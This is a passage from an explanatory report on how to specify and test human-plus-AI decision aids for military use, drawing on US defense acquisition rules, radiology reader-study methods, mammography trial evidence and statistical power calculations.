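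3. **Baseline.** The same operators shall judge comparable vehicles with their current equipment during the same test, half of them starting with the aid and half without it. The lower end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the gain from the aid shall be above zero.
4. **Limits.** At night, the lower end of that interval shall be above −3 percentage points. Operators using the aid shall wrongly label no more than 25 vehicles per 1,000 as hostile, and no more than one operator in ten shall score below 75%.
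5. **Operators.** The test agency shall choose qualified imagery analysts by lot from the units due to receive the aid. They shall complete the standard eight-hour course and have no other practice with it.
6. **Cases and conditions.** The test agency shall draw vehicles at random from mission recordings that neither the supplier nor the operators have seen. Half shall be hostile. Operators shall work four-hour watches at mission pace, and testers shall weight the scores as 80% day and 20% night.
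7. **Missing answers.** Late and blank answers count as wrong. Testers may exclude a vehicle only if the test equipment failed, and shall decide this without knowing the operator's answer or whether the operator had the aid.
8. **Check on the test.** Before anyone sees the aided scores, testers shall confirm that the operators' average with current equipment lies between 77% and 83%. If it doesn't, they shall repeat the test with new operators or vehicles.

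Suppose aided operators score 86.8%, the unaided baseline is 80%, and the interval for the gain runs from 2.8 to 10.8 points. The aid meets the threshold and beats the baseline. At night, operators score 78% both with and without it. Because there were few night images, the interval for the night difference runs from −5 to +5 points. The aid therefore fails the night limit, even though the best estimate is that it does no harm there.

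In that case, the test plan is at fault. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers distinguishes a requirement that is testable in principle from one for which testers can build a workable test program. A test team that estimated the likely width of the night interval beforehand would have asked for more night images or a wider margin.

The objective needs a similar check. It is 92%, just above the 91.8% that an ideal operator could reach with a yes-or-no aid, so meeting it would require a display that shows how strong the AI's evidence is. The supplier should know this before designing the display.

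No military AI aid appears to have a published requirement of this kind, though some may exist among the many requirements documents that services don't make public. The idea is older than modern AI. Army engineers have long rated night-vision sights by the distance at which a trained observer has a given chance of identifying a vehicle, following experiments that the Army scientist John Johnson reported in 1958.

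### Which document holds which part

Few officials would approve a capability requirement with eight clauses of test procedure. They can split the text between documents, as long as all of them refer to one set of definitions:

| Document | What belongs in it for the invented aid |
|---|---|
| Capability requirement | The task, the kind of operator, the threshold and objective, the baseline and the limits |
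| Test and evaluation strategy | How testers choose operators and vehicles, the weights, the statistics and the rule for missing answers |
| Contract | What the supplier delivers for the test, and any payment that depends on the result |

The Department of Defense instruction on operational testing says that test planning should start in parallel with the acquisition strategy, so that it can inform all three documents. Testers should therefore see the draft before a supplier signs a contract. The instruction also calls for a formal process for deciding which data from earlier combined tests count towards the operational evaluation. That process could also include the rule on missing answers, so that the rule is set before anyone sees the scores.

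The contract has to secure the data as well as the equipment. Testers of the invented aid would need a log of the AI's answer for each vehicle, what appeared on the screen and when. If the supplier owns the log and the contract doesn't mention it, testers may have only the operators' answers and no way to tell over-reliance from under-reliance. Even on a large program like the T-7A Red Hawk, a training jet, Air Force officials struggled to get data in time, and cybersecurity rules made large files hard to transfer, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

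Software such as the invented aid may take the software acquisition pathway, which has lighter documents and is meant for programs that deliver frequent releases. Under the Pentagon's 2020 instruction for the pathway, a capability needs statement describes the need in broad terms, and a user agreement commits the program manager and the users' organization to keeping users involved. Users then assess the value of the delivered software at least once a year.

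The needs statement can set out the threshold, the objective and the baseline in a few lines. The user agreement is the natural place to commit operators to the test, for example 24 analysts for three days every six months. The yearly assessment could include a short comparison of operators' performance with and without the aid.

The Navy was the only service that did not concur when GAO recommended in 2025 that test plans include such an agreement, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. A Navy program can still sign one, but its test team may have to negotiate for operators case by case.

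### Who approves the requirement now

Until 2025, important requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs and led by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sat at the top of that system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported that on 20 August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS within 120 days, letting the services set requirements again after 22 years. The deadline was mid-December, and the acquisition university's log dates the replacement to January 2026.

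No single document took the place of JCIDS. Under the Department of Defense memo *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, each service determines its own requirements. Every year, the council now identifies and ranks "Key Operational Problems" for the joint force and the capability gaps behind them. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board connects those priorities to funding.

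If the invented aid were an Army program, the Army would approve the 85% threshold. The Marine Corps could buy the same aid and set the threshold at 80%, or require only algorithm accuracy. The change may also weaken the testing office's influence on wording. The 2024 instruction makes the office's director an adviser to the council on requirements, but that advice matters less for an aid whose requirement the council no longer approves. The office can still object later, when it reviews the test plan of a program on its oversight list.

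The services are still writing their new rules. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, found that their reform plans give stakeholders a say in portfolio managers' decisions but do not fully adopt iterative development or let those managers make trade-offs. GAO attributes this partly to hesitancy within the services to give managers full power, and recommends adjustments before the policies become final.

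Giving the invented program's manager more power to make trade-offs would help by letting them field an aid that reaches 87% now instead of waiting a year for 92%. But a manager who could also lower the 85% threshold, and who has authority to release the equipment, could turn any failure into a pass. Under a simple rule separating the two powers, the manager could trade freely between the threshold and the objective, but only the service's requirements authority could change the threshold, in writing, before anyone sees the results.

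### When the AI does not exist yet

Officials usually write a requirement before anyone has built the system, so they can't know how good the AI will be or how operators will use it. This is a bigger problem for a requirement on the algorithm's accuracy than for one on joint performance, because the operators, their task and their current equipment already exist. A service can measure the 80% baseline before it invites bids, and can ask commanders what accuracy the mission needs.

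The concept of employment may change. The invented aid might start by putting a label beside each image and end up hiding most images. Clause 1 would then no longer describe the operators' task.

The requirement should mark some values as provisional and give each one a date. The first version could read "85% (provisional; the requirements authority shall confirm or change this value after the prototype trial and before the acceptance test begins)". The requirement should name the task and the result but no particular display or type of model, so that developers can change the design. If the concept of employment changes, the requirements authority should have to approve the text again.

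### Easy cases and hand-picked crews

Any pass mark tempts people to make the test easier. The operational testing instruction partly guards against this by requiring trained operators and the full range of relevant environments, including extreme ones. But it does not specify which trained operators take part or how many images show each condition.

Excusing a few weak analysts can be enough to change a test's result. Suppose a lottery picks 25 analysts and a commander excuses the weakest five. If analysts' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the remaining 20 will average nearly 2 points higher than the full 25, so an aid that would have scored 84% could pass. The test agency should therefore draw a list of reserves in the same lottery, replace anyone excused with the next name on the list, and report every replacement with the reason.

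Clause 8 catches many attempts of this kind, because strong crews and clear images both raise the unaided score. It misses cases where the two effects cancel out, such as a weak crew with easy images. Testers can separate them by mixing in old images that a large earlier group of unaided operators identified 80% of the time:

| Unaided score on old images | Unaided score on new images | Likely explanation |
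|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Typical crew, typical images |
| 80% | 88% | Easy images |
| 88% | 88% | Strong crew |
| 74% | 80% | Weak crew, easy images |

The old images have to stay secret, and differences of a point or two may be chance.

New images can also be easy only for the AI, perhaps because they resemble its training data. Unaided operators would still score 80% on them, so the table would not show the problem. To check for it, testers should run the AI alone on the test images and on a much larger random sample of mission recordings. If the invented AI scored 97% on the test images and 90% on the recordings, testers should draw a new set of test images.

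A program may also be tempted to do the opposite and make the baseline worse, for example by having operators do the unaided part at the end of a long day or with an outdated screen. Clause 3 guards against the fatigue problem by having half the operators start without the aid. Testers can prevent the equipment problem by checking that the equipment used in the unaided part matches what units use.

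### When the threat changes

According to GAO, new weapons take an average of 12 years to reach service members. Software can arrive much sooner, but an enemy can change its camouflage in weeks. The instruction on operational testing requires testers to use the latest intelligence, so the test gets harder as the enemy adapts, while the number in the requirement stays the same.

Suppose the enemy starts covering its vehicles with a new kind of netting. Operators' scores with current equipment fall from 80% to 65%, and their scores with the invented aid reach 78%. The aid now adds 13 points, almost twice as much as before, but it fails the 85% threshold, and the unaided score falls outside the range in clause 8.

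The clause that compares the aid with current equipment can be permanent, because the comparison still makes sense when the threat changes. The fixed numbers should refer to a dated description of the threat, and officials should review them every year and whenever intelligence staff revise the description. A new number should apply only to tests that haven't started, or officials could use a review to pass a failing aid. The contract should name the version of the description that the supplier agreed to, and the government should pay for work that a later version makes necessary.

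## The reader study in radiology as a test design

Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious spots on an image and leaves the decision to them, much as the invented vehicle aid would for analysts. Radiology has a standard method for testing such software together with its users, called the multi-reader multi-case study. Many radiologists (the readers) judge many patients' images (the cases) with and without the software, and the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger groups.

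Under American regulations, the maker of software that looks for breast cancer, lung nodules or tooth decay must show that it improves readers' performance before selling it, as FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains. The document's advice on how to show this is not binding, but the requirement is. The Pentagon's AI testing manual does not require military AI to improve its users' performance. FDA also expects makers to test the software alone, which is consistent with the moderate claim about joint performance.

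### Running a reader study

The readers should resemble the people who will use the product. The FDA warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent readers elsewhere. Before the test, the readers practice with the aid on cases that are not in the test.

The test must use cases that the developers have never used. A natural sample would contain very few positive cases. If 5 women in 1,000 have breast cancer at screening, investigators would need about 50,000 mammograms to get 250 cancers. They therefore enrich the sample by adding positive cases until these make up a much larger share of the test, often half. Enrichment can leave sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom readers correctly clear) unchanged, but it changes precision. Readers may also behave differently if they notice that half the patients are ill.

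FDA also accepts "stress tests", which contain more difficult cases than usual. It advises against picking cases by how the aid performed on them, since that would bias the result.

Next, investigators establish the ground truth, the correct answer for each case. For cancer the evidence is usually a biopsy, and for a healthy patient it may be a year or two without a diagnosis. If experts have to judge the images instead, they can't also serve as readers.

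If users will see the aid's output from the start, FDA suggests a crossover design. In one session, readers judge half of the cases with the aid and half without it. After a break, they judge the same cases with the two halves swapped, so practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. FDA recommends a break of at least four weeks, called a washout interval, so that readers forget the images. It also recommends presenting the cases in random order.

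If the aid is meant for a second look, readers can commit to an answer, see the aid's output immediately and then revise. This sequential design removes day-to-day variation in the reader, but it gives readers extra time for the aided answer. Readers may also be less thorough at first if they know help is coming. To discourage this, investigators can withhold the aid on a random share of cases and reveal which ones only after the reader has given a first answer.

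A study is fully crossed if every reader judges every case. In a split-plot layout, each group of readers has its own set of cases. This table compares the work involved, using invented numbers and counting both conditions:

| Layout | Readings per reader | Total readings | Readers per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed, 24 readers and 600 cases | 1,200 | 28,800 | 24 |
| Split-plot, four groups of 6 readers with 150 cases each | 300 | 7,200 | 6 |
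| Fully crossed, 24 readers and 150 cases | 300 | 7,200 | 24 |

Full crossing gives the most power for a given number of cases. When readers' time is the scarce resource, as it usually is with military analysts, the split-plot layout is often better because it covers four times as many cases as the small crossed study with no more work.

### Why both readers and cases count as samples

Suppose six operators each judge 1,000 images with and without the invented vehicle aid. Their accuracy changes by +15, +12, +6, +2, −4 and −7 percentage points, an average gain of 4. An analyst who treated the 6,000 pairs of judgments as independent might report a margin of error of about 1 point, which might be fair for these six people on these images. But the aid is meant for other operators, and two of the six did worse with it. A 95% interval that allows only for differences between operators runs from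 about −5 to +13 points, so another group might not benefit at all.

The same applies to cases. Five hundred video frames from five flights may show only a few dozen vehicles in five kinds of weather. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) similarly note, when discussing how to separate training data from test data, that several images of one patient are different but not independent.

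Petrick and colleagues, of the FDA, write that a result can extend to new readers and patients only if both samples are representative and the analysis accounts for variation in both. Statisticians call this treating readers and cases as random effects. Free software can do the calculation, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Six volunteers from one enthusiastic unit would still represent only that kind of unit.

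### Two studies of breast imaging

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, tested an AI aid with 17 radiologists at a hospital in Singapore. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, tested another with six radiologists in South Korea. The South Korean research team included staff of the company that makes the aid. Both studies were fully crossed.

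| | Goh and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 mammograms, half with cancer | 258 ultrasound examinations, half with cancer |
| Washout | One month | Two weeks |
| Area under the ROC curve | Up by about 0.03 or less for residents, not significant | 0.921 to 0.953, significant |
| Accuracy, without and with AI | Junior residents 75.8% to 78.9%, senior residents 76.1% to 80.4%, consultants 82.3% to 83.9% | 79.1% to 83.9%, not significant |
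| Accuracy of AI alone (calculated from published counts) | About 85% | About 87% |

In Singapore the residents (radiologists still in training) became significantly more accurate, mostly because they found more cancers, but the area under the curve did not rise significantly. In South Korea the area rose significantly but accuracy did not. The area is calculated from readers' graded scores, while accuracy is calculated from the decisions they made.

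The estimated 4.8-point gain in accuracy in the ultrasound study was larger than any gain found in Singapore, but with only six readers the interval around it ran from −2.4 to +11.9 points. One specialist correctly cleared 75% of the benign cases without the aid and 64% with it, while two of the least experienced readers improved by 20 points or more.

The statistics may also explain some of the contrast. Goh and colleagues analysed the area under the curve with a method designed for samples of both readers and cases. They used a permutation test for accuracy and don't explain whether it allowed for differences between readers. If it didn't, the residents' gain is less certain than it looks.

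Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, show how far sensitivity and specificity can diverge from the area under the ROC curve. Ten radiologists looked for growths in the colon on 107 patients' scans, with and without a computer aid. With the aid, three of the five readers the paper uses as examples gained 13 to 22 percentage points in sensitivity and lost 4 to 15 points in specificity. The area under the curve got worse for all three. Readers had scored only the spots they believed were growths, so most of the curve was extrapolated. For one reader, raising the scores of two false alarms moved the area from 0.84 to 0.96.

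FDA recommends the area under the curve as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary measures. Acceptance of a military aid should depend mainly on sensitivity and specificity, with the area under the curve secondary, because operators label a vehicle hostile or not and their unit acts on that label.

Neither aid appears to have produced synergy. In the Singapore study, the published counts of disagreements between readers and the AI match the accuracy figures only if they describe the aided readings. In that case, they imply that the AI alone was right about 85% of the time, and every group of readers did worse than that with the AI's help. Junior residents disagreed with the AI in 838 of 4,500 readings, and the AI was right in two-thirds of those.

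In the ultrasound study, the aid also lowered readers' accuracy from 45% to 36% on the 33 cases that the AI got wrong. It raised their accuracy from 84% to 91% on the other 225 cases. (These percentages are calculated from the published counts.) The gain outweighed the loss overall only because the AI was usually right.

Both teams had every reader do the unaided session first, so practice could account for some of the improvement and much of the time saved. Kwon and colleagues defend this order by citing FDA's support for sequential reading. But FDA's version keeps out day-to-day variation by showing readers the aid immediately after their first answer, and waiting two weeks between readings removes that advantage.

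### Whether the results carry over to practice

Mammography offers an early test of how well laboratory results predict practice. FDA approved the first computer aids for reading mammograms in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare raised its payments for using them. By 2008, radiologists used them on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced a computer aid between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the aid led to 32% more women being called back for further tests and 20% more having biopsies, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20.

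Those radiologists were new to the aids and mostly read film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with an aid and 87.3% without one, and specificity was almost identical. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the aid made no difference. Neither study assigned the aids at random, so other differences between facilities could have affected the results.

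Lehman and colleagues point out that early studies in favor of the aids measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. Those studies tested the algorithm's accuracy, so part of the failure in this history came from using the wrong criterion, not from reader studies.

Testers should convert results from a test set enriched with cancers to the real base rate before anyone relies on them, as one early reader study shows. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. With the aid, they detected 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but also called back 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. That looks like a fair trade when a quarter of the cases are cancers, but if 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes mean about 140 extra false alarms for each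 extra cancer detected. Fenton's team later estimated 156 from real practice, though the close match is partly luck because the test cancers were unusually hard to see.

The older aids had some success. An English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using an aid with the usual two readers. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, but the single reader called back slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). This shows that an aid might replace a second reader, but the trial did not test whether a reader does better with an aid than alone.

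The strongest evidence on current AI is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial allowed a ratio of up to 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior by a narrow margin. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

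Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% fewer readings, according to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

In the MASAI trial, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The AI also marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of directing radiologists' time to where it was most useful. An ordinary reader study, in which everyone reads every case, would not have measured the second effect.

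Petrick and colleagues describe reader studies as a way to isolate the effect of an aid, not to measure how well clinicians perform in the real world. Military officials should treat them the same way. They can use a reader study to cheaply reject an aid that doesn't help under favorable conditions. If the aid passes, they still need a field comparison, preferably one that assigns the aid to some units or missions at random before everyone has it.

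### Adapting the design to vehicles and sonar

Most parts of the design have a direct military equivalent:

| Element | Radiology | Invented vehicle aid | Sonar search for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Radiologist | Imagery analyst chosen by lot | Sonar operator from one of several units |
| Case | One patient, with all images | One vehicle sighting, with all frames | One stretch of seabed, with all passes over it |
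| Ground truth | Biopsy or follow-up | Vehicles placed on a range, or later identification on the ground | Dummy mines at surveyed positions, with divers checking other objects |
| Unaided condition | Usual reading without the aid | Current equipment | Current display without the software's markings |
| Enrichment | Half the patients have cancer | Half the vehicles are hostile | Extra dummy mines |
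| Washout | At least four weeks | At least four weeks, or different but comparable images | At least four weeks, or a different but comparable area |
| Correct answer | Right decision to call the patient back or not | Right label within 60 seconds | Mark within a set distance of a mine |

Using different images in the two conditions avoids the wait but adds variation, because one set may be harder. Testers can deal with this by giving half the operators set A with the aid and set B without it, and the other half the reverse.

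The scoring rule needs particular care in sonar. The FDA wants investigators to decide in advance how close a reader's mark must be to the real abnormality to count. The same rule should apply in both conditions, but it did not in the sonar experiment by Smith and colleagues.

Military testers should also exclude fewer images. Goh and colleagues left out poor-quality mammograms, which a hospital can usually retake. A drone crew often can't go back for a better picture, so the test should include blurred images.

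Labeled images of enemy equipment are scarce, so a program will want to reuse them. FDA's safeguards for reuse would suit it well. Testers would draw cases at random from a growing library, limit how often each case is used, recruit new readers for each test, and show the developers only summary results.

### Where the design stops working

Reader studies are designed for people who judge cases alone. If a crew shares the task, each crew counts as one reader, so a study with 24 readers would need 24 crews, or 96 operators at four per crew. Testing operators individually would require fewer people but would not measure how the crew performs together.

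An enemy, unlike a tumor, can also learn which images the software gets wrong, and may then cover more of its vehicles with whatever netting fools it. A random sample of past cases can't show how well operators will do after such a change. Testers can add a separate set of cases made by a team whose job is to fool the software, but they can only guess how common such tricks will become.

Ground truth is also often weaker than in radiology, where a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Troops may inspect the vehicles they strike but never the ones they let pass, so any hostile vehicles they missed may go unrecorded. If experts label the images instead and 5% of their labels are wrong, an operator who is always right will score only 95%. An AI trained on labels with the same mistakes will score above its true accuracy, and so will operators who copy it. Placing known vehicles on a range avoids the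 problem but makes the scenes less realistic.

Readers in a study know that no patient depends on their answer, and the FDA warns that this may change how they read. The ultrasound readers took a median of three to six seconds per case, whereas a real examination, including scanning and reporting, takes 10 to 15 minutes. Time pressure is easier for military testers to add, because they can set the pace and make operators work a full watch, but they can't reproduce the fear of being shot at.

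The reader study design fails when a decision changes what the operator sees next. In a reader study, every reader sees the same images whatever they answer. On a mission, calling a vehicle suspicious may send the drone closer, which produces a better picture of that vehicle and none of the next one. After a few decisions, two operators are no longer judging the same cases, so testers can't compare their answers image by image.

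This problem also arises in colonoscopy, where the doctor steers the camera and so determines what the software sees. Researchers therefore randomly assign patients to an examination with or without the software. In one such trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez reviews, doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Military testers could likewise randomly assign whole scenarios to be run with or without the machine, then compare how the missions ended. A four-hour scenario would then provide one result, whereas a reader study might collect several hundred judgments in the same time.

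## How many operators and how many cases a test needs

Testers who borrow the reader-study design still have to decide how many operators and cases to use. Suppose five operators, working without the invented vehicle aid, each label the same 200 vehicles. Their 1,000 decisions are not independent observations, because one operator's carelessness can affect all 200 of that person's labels, and one badly blurred image can mislead all five operators.

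Suppose five operators each judge the same 200 vehicles, making 1,000 decisions in total. They are right 80% of the time on average, but their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Some vehicles are also harder than others, so the share of operators who would get a given vehicle right varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 1,000 decisions then measure average accuracy only about as precisely as 196 independent ones would. With 2,000 vehicles, the figure rises to about 300. Adding more vehicles can't raise it past 320 with only five operators.

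### The variance of a difference

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. Ten repeats of a study with 40% power would find a real effect about four times, as *How big a sample do I need?* explains. Researchers usually want at least 80%.

To work out the power, testers need to know how much the measured difference between two conditions would vary if they repeated the whole test with new operators and new cases. Radiologists' reader studies commonly use a model that the statisticians Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. If r operators all judge the same cases in both conditions, the variance of the difference is:

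variance = (2 ÷ r) × [σ²(TR) + Var − Cov1 + (r − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

A covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together. For a test with and without an aid, the terms mean:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ²(TR) | How much the aid's true benefit differs from one operator to another (half the variance of their true gains) |
| Var | How much one operator's score in one condition would vary with a new sample of cases, including the operator's own inconsistency |
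| Cov1 | Covariance, due to the choice of cases, between one operator's aided and unaided scores |
| Cov2 | The same for two operators' scores in one condition |
| Cov3 | The same for one operator's aided score and another's unaided score |

Cov1 has a minus sign because an easy set of images raises an operator's aided and unaided scores together, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that luck. Cov2 − Cov3 measures the luck that all operators share in one condition but not in the other. For example, the sample may contain many images on which the aid misleads everybody. Adding operators doesn't average this out, since they all see the same images.

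*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) defines the terms in the same way, and its power calculation uses the square of the expected difference divided by this variance. For the paper's worked example, with seven readers and 148 cases, the formula above gives a ratio of 8.44, which matches the published figure.

In one study, five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on 114 patients' MRI scans, shown in two ways. Hillis and Schartz used this study to calculate how many cases a new study would need for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. It would need 134 cases with eight readers, 170 with six, and 213 with five. With three readers, 2,000 cases would not be enough.

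### A worked example

Suppose the invented vehicle aid raises operators' accuracy by 5 percentage points on average, and σ²(TR) is 0.0016. The true gains then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so nearly one operator in five does worse with the aid. Suppose also that with 100 cases, Var − Cov1 is 0.0010 and Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.0002. For six operators:

variance = (2 ÷ 6) × [0.0016 + 0.0010 + 5 × 0.0002] = 0.0012

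The square root of this variance is the standard error, about 3.5 points. A measured gain is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, here 6.8 points. When the true gain is 5 points, the measured gain reaches that threshold only about 30% of the time.

With 300 cases instead of 100, Var and the covariances fall to a third, but σ²(TR) stays the same. In *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating*, doubling the cases likewise halves Var and leaves σ²(TR) unchanged. The power for the invented aid comes out as follows:

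| | 100 cases | 300 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 operators | 30% | 44% | 58% |
| 24 operators | 53% | 84% | 99% |
| Unlimited operators | 70% | 99% | 100% |

Adding only operators or only cases is not enough. If testers keep the same 100 vehicles, they would still have a 30% chance of missing the gain even if they recruited every analyst in the service. The chance would be 42% if they kept the same six operators and used a million images.

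These figures use the normal curve, which makes small tests look slightly better than they are. With the method that Hillis and Schartz recommend, the 30% becomes roughly 26% and the 84% becomes 83%. The invented requirement set out earlier assumed an uncertainty of 4 points either way, and achieving that would take about 12 operators and 300 cases.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), extending their 2014 method, show that the ceiling on power appears in most designs where a sample of people responds to a sample of items and only one sample grows. Researchers often overlook this. In one field, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. If people and items contribute similar amounts of variation, enlarging the smaller sample is usually better.

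The split-plot layout also increases power without giving the operators more work. If the 24 operators form four groups of six and each group gets its own 100 vehicles, power rises from 53% to 82%. The test then needs 300 more vehicles with known identities, which may be hard to find.

A test needs fewer cases if the analysis treats the operators as fixed, ignoring how other operators might differ. In the MRI example with five readers, this cuts the number of cases needed from 213 to 126, but the result then applies only to those five readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general.

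### Errors too rare to appear

Showing that a serious error is rare can take far more trials than measuring average accuracy. Suppose commanders want evidence that operators using the invented aid will label a civilian bus hostile on fewer than 1% of vehicles. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 vehicles in a row without that error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 clean trials are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

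upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n, after no failures in n independent trials

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing a rate below 1% takes 300 trials if there are no failures, and about 475 if there is one. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so good systems will often fail such a test.

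A test needs fewer trials if less certainty is acceptable. *Probability-informed testing for reliability assurance through Bayesian hypothesis methods* calculates that, without earlier data, it takes about 700 trials without a failure to show with 50% probability that a device fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. That still leaves a 50% probability that the device fails more often.

Five operators who each label 60 vehicles provide 300 trials, but those trials are not independent if some operators are more prone to an error than others. Suppose one operator in ten is prone to the bus error and the others never make it. There is a 59% chance that none of the five is prone to it, in which case the test would show no bus errors however many vehicles they labeled.

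Testers can save a lot of effort by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose they run the invented AI alone on a large set of labeled recordings and find that one vehicle in 200 is a bus that the AI calls hostile. If operators let through fewer than one in five of those errors, and never make the mistake when the AI is right, the combined rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show that operators let through fewer than one in five, testers would need 15 cases that the AI gets wrong, ideally each with a different operator, and no failures. Getting the same evidence from ordinary vehicles would take 3,000 trials. Testers would have to hide the 15 cases among many ordinary ones so that operators don't start looking for them.

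### Tests with only a few crews

Stored images make tests of this size practical, but field exercises are rarely that large. The main IVAS comparison involved one infantry company and three missions. *How Much Testing is Enough?* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) reports that missile defense analysts typically have scattered partial tests, some simulation results and a few live tests of the whole system. Chance's *Informing the Warfighter* points out that exercises also introduce uncontrolled variation, including changes in the weather and in the operators.

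Suppose four crews each run a mission with the invented aid and a comparable one without it, and all four do better with it. If the aid made no difference, each crew would have an even chance of doing better, so all four would improve by luck in one test in 16, or about 6% of the time. That is well above the 2.5% risk of a false pass that regulators accept. A test that only counts how many crews improve needs at least six crews, and with six, all of them have to improve. The size of each crew's gain adds information, but with four crews the result depends heavily on assumptions about how gains vary.

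Planners sometimes deal with a shortage of units by assuming they are alike. The Army's operational test of the Stryker, an armored vehicle, compared a brigade equipped with it against a light infantry brigade. The National Academies' *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* observes that planners used earlier data in their power calculations but hardly at all in deciding how to allocate the trials. They therefore could not add trials in environments that had already caused problems.

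The National Academies also described a plan with eight test runs, covering half the possible combinations of mission, terrain, intensity of fighting and pair of companies. It relies on the assumption that the choice of companies would not change the effects of the other factors. If that is wrong, evaluators can mistake a difference between companies for an effect of terrain and intensity. The assumption may be reasonable for a vehicle, but it is riskier for an AI aid, whose benefit depends on how each crew responds to its advice.

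### Getting more from a small test

The easiest way to reduce the number of operators a test needs is to have each crew work both with and without the aid. In the MRI example, eight readers who saw both kinds of display gave the same statistical power as 20 readers in two groups of ten, with nearly the same number of cases. But each crew has to be available for longer, experience in one condition can carry over to the other, and participants may guess what the test is for.

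A small trial beforehand helps testers decide how many operators and cases they need. Hillis and Schartz prefer variances from a pilot or a similar earlier study to guesses, but researchers rarely publish all the figures others need. In 1998 the National Academies proposed preliminary tests because the data for setting a sample size are sometimes missing. A recent dental study, *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*, used a pilot and a version of the same AI model to plan its test. With 12 readers, it needed at least 223 cases with tooth decay to have 85% power to detect a 10-point difference in sensitivity.

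A pilot study can also mislead. With five operators, the true σ²(TR) could plausibly be from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. Taking the expected gain from a pilot study is even riskier. If a pilot study of the invented aid showed a gain of 10 points by chance when the true gain was 5, planners would calculate that six operators and 100 cases gave them 82% power, when they would actually have 30%. Hillis and Schartz advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

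Measuring each case on a continuous scale gives more information than scoring it as right or wrong. Suppose decision times follow a bell curve and the deadline falls at the average. A hundred measured times then detect a small shift about as well as 157 records of whether the operator met the deadline. This reduces the noise within each operator's score, but not the variation between operators in how much the aid helps. A continuous measure may also change when the outcome does not, as the area under the curve did in the South Korean ultrasound study, so it is better used alongside the pass mark than in place of it.

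Testers can also let the results determine when to stop. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), a Navy officer wanted a rule for ending anti-aircraft fire trials early, and the statistician Abraham Wald devised one in 1943. With Wald's method, testers compare two hypotheses after every observation and stop once the evidence favors one strongly enough. On average, this takes considerably fewer observations than a fixed-size test with the same risks of error.

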